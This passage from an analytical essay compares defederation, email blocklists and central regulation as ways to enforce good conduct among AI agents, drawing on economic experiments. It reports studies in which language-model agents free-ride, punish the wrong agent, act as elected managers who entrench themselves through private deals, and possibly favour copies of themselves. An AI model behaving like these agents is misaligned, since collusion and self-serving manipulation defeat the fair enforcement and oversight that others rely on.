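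The 21 per cent drop also doesn't measure the effect of a boycott. To keep the effects of separate blocks apart, the team left out accounts affected by blocks on several different days, which probably removed many accounts on the most widely blocked servers. Administrators also don't block at random, and the matching can only correct for differences that the data recorded.

### Users who did nothing wrong

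A block applies to everyone on a server. In *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021), a study of Pleroma, only 4.2 per cent of users on rejected servers had shared harmful posts. The other 95.8 per cent lost contact with the blocking servers too, though some of them may have been unwelcome for other reasons. A block can also hurt people on a third server if that server reaches part of the network mainly through the rejected one.

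*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) points out that Mastodon's own documentation contradicts the idea that innocent users can move to another server and take everything with them. Whether their followers can move with them also depends on the servers' software.

Blocking all of one firm's agents is easier to justify than blocking a whole Mastodon server. The server's users are mostly strangers to one another, but firm Y controls all 200 copies of B and can correct or withdraw every one. If a hosting company ran agents for 1,000 small firms under one identifier, members that blocked it because of one firm's leak would also cut off 999 innocent firms, as happens to users on the Fediverse. Each firm therefore needs its own identity and record, which it keeps when it changes hosts.

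### Shared blocklists

Fediverse administrators are often volunteers who can't investigate thousands of servers, so many rely on blocklists that others have compiled. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that about a fifth of Mastodon servers published their blocklists, and compared five widely used shared lists. Some included a server only if many other servers had blocked it, while others relied on the severity of the offence or the judgement of the list's maintainer.

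The team also interviewed 12 moderators from seven countries, who wanted protection before trouble reached their users but worried about blocking harmless servers. They asked for lists that gave evidence for each entry and let them choose categories of offence and vote on entries together. Without evidence, a moderator who imports a list can't tell whether a server was listed for harassment or because of a quarrel between administrators.

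A consensus among servers is also less reliable if the servers copy one another. Suppose a list includes any server that at least five of ten trusted servers block, and each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a given honest server. If they decide independently, the list will wrongly include that server about once in 16,000 cases. If five of them automatically import the same outside list, one mistake on that list is enough, and the chance rises to about one in 20. Agents that run the same language model could produce the same false consensus without copying one another.

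### Email

Email is a federation with a longer record than the Fediverse. Colglazier and colleagues compare defederation to spam filters, which often reject everything from a particular domain or server. A receiving server typically proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the sending server's internet address in one or more shared blocklists. These use the directory that translates domain names. For the address 203.0.113.7, the server looks up a name such as `7.113.0.203.list.example`, and a positive answer means the address is on the list.
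2. It checks whether the owner of the sender's domain has authorised that address to send the domain's mail (a standard called SPF).
3. It verifies a digital signature on the message with a public key that the domain's owner publishes (DKIM).
4. It checks that a domain which passed one of these two tests matches the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. If none does, the server considers the domain owner's published request to deliver, quarantine or reject such mail (DMARC).
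5. It filters the remaining mail by content and by its own record of the sender.

Steps 2 to 4 establish only where a message came from. A spammer can register a domain and authenticate every message correctly. But he can no longer easily use a bank's reputation, and complaints about his mail count against his own domain.

List keepers find many spammers with traps, which are addresses that belong to nobody and have never signed up for anything. Anyone who writes to one has probably guessed or bought it. Traps let list keepers detect spammers without relying on victims, much as undercover offers could expose a leaking translator.

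These methods keep most spam away from readers. In 2006, the computer scientists Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster reported that about 80 per cent of the spam they had collected came from addresses on at least one of eight blocklists. By Google's own account, Gmail now blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Yet the security firm Kaspersky estimates that nearly half of all email is still spam. Spammers keep trying because sending another million messages costs them so little.

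#### Appeals and errors

When a server rejects mail because of a blocklist, it usually returns an error message that names the list, so the sender can ask for removal. At Spamhaus, the best-known blocklist operator, senders can remove some types of entry themselves once they have fixed the problem, while for others their internet provider has to make the request. A receiving server can also make an exception for a sender it trusts. Appeals are much harder when a large provider puts mail in the spam folder because of its own secret score, since the sender gets no error message and may not find out for weeks.

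Courts have offered little help. In 2006, a US court ordered Spamhaus, then based in Britain, to pay the marketing company e360 Insight $11.7 million for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus hadn't defended itself. In 2011, an appeals court reduced the award to $3 because e360 had failed to prove its losses.

A shared list can also do harm when nobody maintains it. The blocklist ORDB closed in December 2006, but some administrators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008 it began to report every address as listed, and servers that still consulted it rejected all incoming mail.

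#### How a few companies came to set the rules

Large email providers can impose rules because so many people read their mail there. In April 2014, Yahoo asked other servers to reject any mail from a Yahoo address that failed the DMARC check. This stopped some forgeries but disrupted mailing lists, which often alter messages and so break their signatures. List operators around the world had to change their software in response.

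In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require authentication and easy unsubscribing from bulk senders, which Google defined as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google also told them to keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email service in 2025. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 per cent. The rules appear to have worked, but small operators had no say in them and in practice had to comply.

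#### From mail servers to agents

Email blocklists work partly because spammers need IP addresses to send from. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so a spammer whose address is blocked has to pay for another. IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that blocklist maintainers often block whole ranges. Agents can replace a blocked key for free, so members of an agent network would have to list the agents' operators instead.

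Mail providers also distrust unknown senders. The operator of a new mail server has to start with a small volume and increase it over several weeks, or large providers will treat its mail as spam. This slow start is an example of the dues that newcomers owe in Friedman and Resnick's model.

A blocklist's speed matters more for agents than for spam because a single offence can do more damage. If a blocklist takes ten minutes to add an offender that can approach 100 counterparties a minute, the offender reaches 1,000 of them before it is blocked. With spam, 1,000 people each lose a few seconds. With agents, if one in 100 hands over a contract worth €50,000, the loss is €500,000. Limiting how much business a new agent can do in its first hours would therefore protect members better than a faster list.

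### Experiments with people

On Mastodon and in email, researchers can't switch punishment on and off to see what changes. Economists do this in the laboratory with a public-goods game, in which each player can keep money or put it into a common pool. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people play such a game in seven groups of 12, for 30 rounds. Each round went like this:

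1. Every player chose to play with or without sanctions.
2. Each received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and everyone who had made the same choice in step 1 shared it equally.
3. Each received another 20 tokens. Players who had chosen sanctions could spend these on one another. One token took three tokens away from another player or gave him one.

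If all 12 play together, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6/12, or about 2.7, so he gains about 17.3 by keeping them. If the other 11 players spend six tokens on punishing him, he loses 18, which makes keeping the tokens unprofitable. If they share the expense equally, each spends only about half a token.

By the last round, 93 per cent of players had chosen sanctions. They contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, while those without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose sanctions by the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings wasn't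 statistically significant.

The economists called the option with sanctions a "sanctioning institution", but there was no central punisher and the players punished each other. The experiment compares punishment by peers with no punishment, so it can't show whether a central punisher would have done better.

Other experiments come closer to that comparison. In one, people could pay in advance into a fund that punished offenders on their behalf. The fund emerged only when it also punished people who hadn't paid into it, and punishment by peers was more stable than the researchers had expected. People in such games sometimes punish those who contribute, but in an experiment that the economist Ernst Fehr and others describe, this almost disappeared when judges made the decisions.

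A federation would face two difficulties that players in Gürerk's game didn't. A leak may stay secret, whereas the players could see exactly what everyone had contributed. Firms that deal under lasting names can also retaliate, as eBay's sellers did. Revenge was difficult in the game because players couldn't recognise one another from round to round.

### Language models as punishers

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave nearly the same game to groups of seven language-model agents for 15 rounds. All seven ran the same model. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If everyone kept everything, each agent would earn 40 tokens a round, and if everyone contributed everything, each would earn 52:

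| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

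The reasoning models often worked out that keeping their tokens would earn them the most, and kept them. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed more than the other two reasoning models but earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. It also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model. Because of budget limits, it and o1-preview played only one run each, while the other models played five.

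The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. The people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. Relying mostly on rewards may be enough among agents willing to contribute, but it is less promising for firm Y, which gains €10,000 from a leak and would need a larger reward to stay honest.

Punishment may not help if agents aim it badly. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports on groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents that played for ten rounds. Letting the agents punish each other brought no gain, and they often punished the wrong agent. In the human experiment that this one follows, punishment increased cooperation. The paper is a working draft and covers a fairly old family of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

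#### Newer reasoning models

Not all reasoning models were as selfish as the early ones. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated in 60 per cent of episodes without information about reputation, 40 percentage points more than ordinary models. They also responded about three times as strongly when their actions were publicly recorded. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. Unlike those models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was clearly in their own interest.

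Training agents to cooperate doesn't remove the need for enforcement. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective objective, but its small version's cooperation in a public-goods game still depended on enforcement. The developers also tested it in a stag hunt, where players earn the most if they hunt together but can choose a smaller guaranteed prize. As training went on, the agents reasoned at greater length but chose the joint hunt less often. They mentioned the safety of the guaranteed prize more often, but not self-interest. Agents may therefore be too cautious to join a boycott, because each doubts that the others will.

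#### Groups with a manager

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested punishment by a single authority. Groups of five agents played a public-goods game for 20 rounds, with five runs per condition. In some groups, one agent was the manager. It saw every contribution and could spend up to ten tokens a round on punishments, each of which took three tokens from another agent.

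According to the paper's abstract, Grok 3 agents went from contributing 16 per cent of the time to 100 per cent once a manager could punish them. But in that comparison, only the groups with a manager could send messages. Grok agents that could send messages but had no manager contributed 95 per cent of the time. For Qwen Plus, messages alone raised the figure from 0 to 62 per cent, and with messages and a manager it was 56 to 76 per cent, depending on the type of manager. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the messages.

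The results also vary a lot between runs. Without messages or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another under the same conditions. Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation in these percentages, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent although it gave only half of its tokens on average.

Mixed groups provide a fairer test of the manager, because agents could send messages both with and without one. With an elected manager, agents in every mix of models contributed 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, contributions dropped by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing, but cooperation broke down when a group had two unwilling members and no manager.

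Elections did little to control the managers. In groups whose agents all ran the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 elections that followed, and in mixed groups the manager changed in only 8.3 per cent of elections. When managers received a salary, agents running most of the models started to offer private deals to win or keep the job. If a federation let its agents elect the keeper of its blocklist, that keeper might be hard to remove, especially if most members used the same model.

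Agents might also go easier on copies of themselves. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found signs that how much GPT Sol 5.6 cared about a counterparty depended on how close the counterparty was to itself. Its cooperation with its copies did not seem to be due to its ability to predict what they would do. If this carries over to enforcement, agents of different firms that run the same model could judge one another leniently, even if the firms are unconnected.

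### Cutting links or a central regulator

No published study seems to have compared decentralised refusal with central enforcement among real agents run by different operators. The closest is the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, the source of the complaint fees discussed earlier. 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods and needed the other two. An agent that accepted a trade could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing.

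After round 50, the researchers added programs that always cheated. There were four at first, then eight, and 16 from round 151. The researchers tried different forms of enforcement in separate runs and measured the average gain of an honest agent:

| Form of enforcement | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade if both sides agree | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
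| Agents cut links to cheats and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A central regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None, but agents can warn each other | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Victims file complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Cutting links, which resembles defederation, finished 5 per cent ahead of the regulator, but it was already ahead before any cheats arrived. Between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, gains hardly changed with either link-cutting or a regulator but fell by 11 per cent without enforcement, so the two methods contained the cheats about equally well.

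With only one run of each, a 5 per cent gap could easily be due to chance. When the researchers later replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the mediated market, honest agents' gains rose by 14 per cent under the first version of the instructions. The researchers think the saboteurs provided extra trade, but the increase may also reflect variation between single runs.

Paying to punish performed worst. The researchers say this was because each agent left the punishing to others. That can't be the whole reason, because with no punishment the agents would have gained about as much as they did without enforcement, and they gained far less, even before the cheats arrived. Perhaps they wasted their gains on punishing one another. Refusing to trade avoids this kind of waste, which is an argument for boycotts over fines among peers.

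The simulation's assumptions favoured both arrangements. Agents that could cut links also saw reputation scores that the software computed from actual trades, so nobody could forge the scores as reviewers have done on ERC-8004. The regulator saw every trade, never made a mistake about the facts and couldn't take bribes. Cheats could not return under new names.

The mediator did best because it made cheating impossible in the trades it handled, which it could do because the goods were units in a program it controlled. A mediator could exchange a payment for a finished translation in the same way, but it could not take back what B had read in the contract. The closest firm X can get is to have B work in a sealed environment that lets out only the translation.
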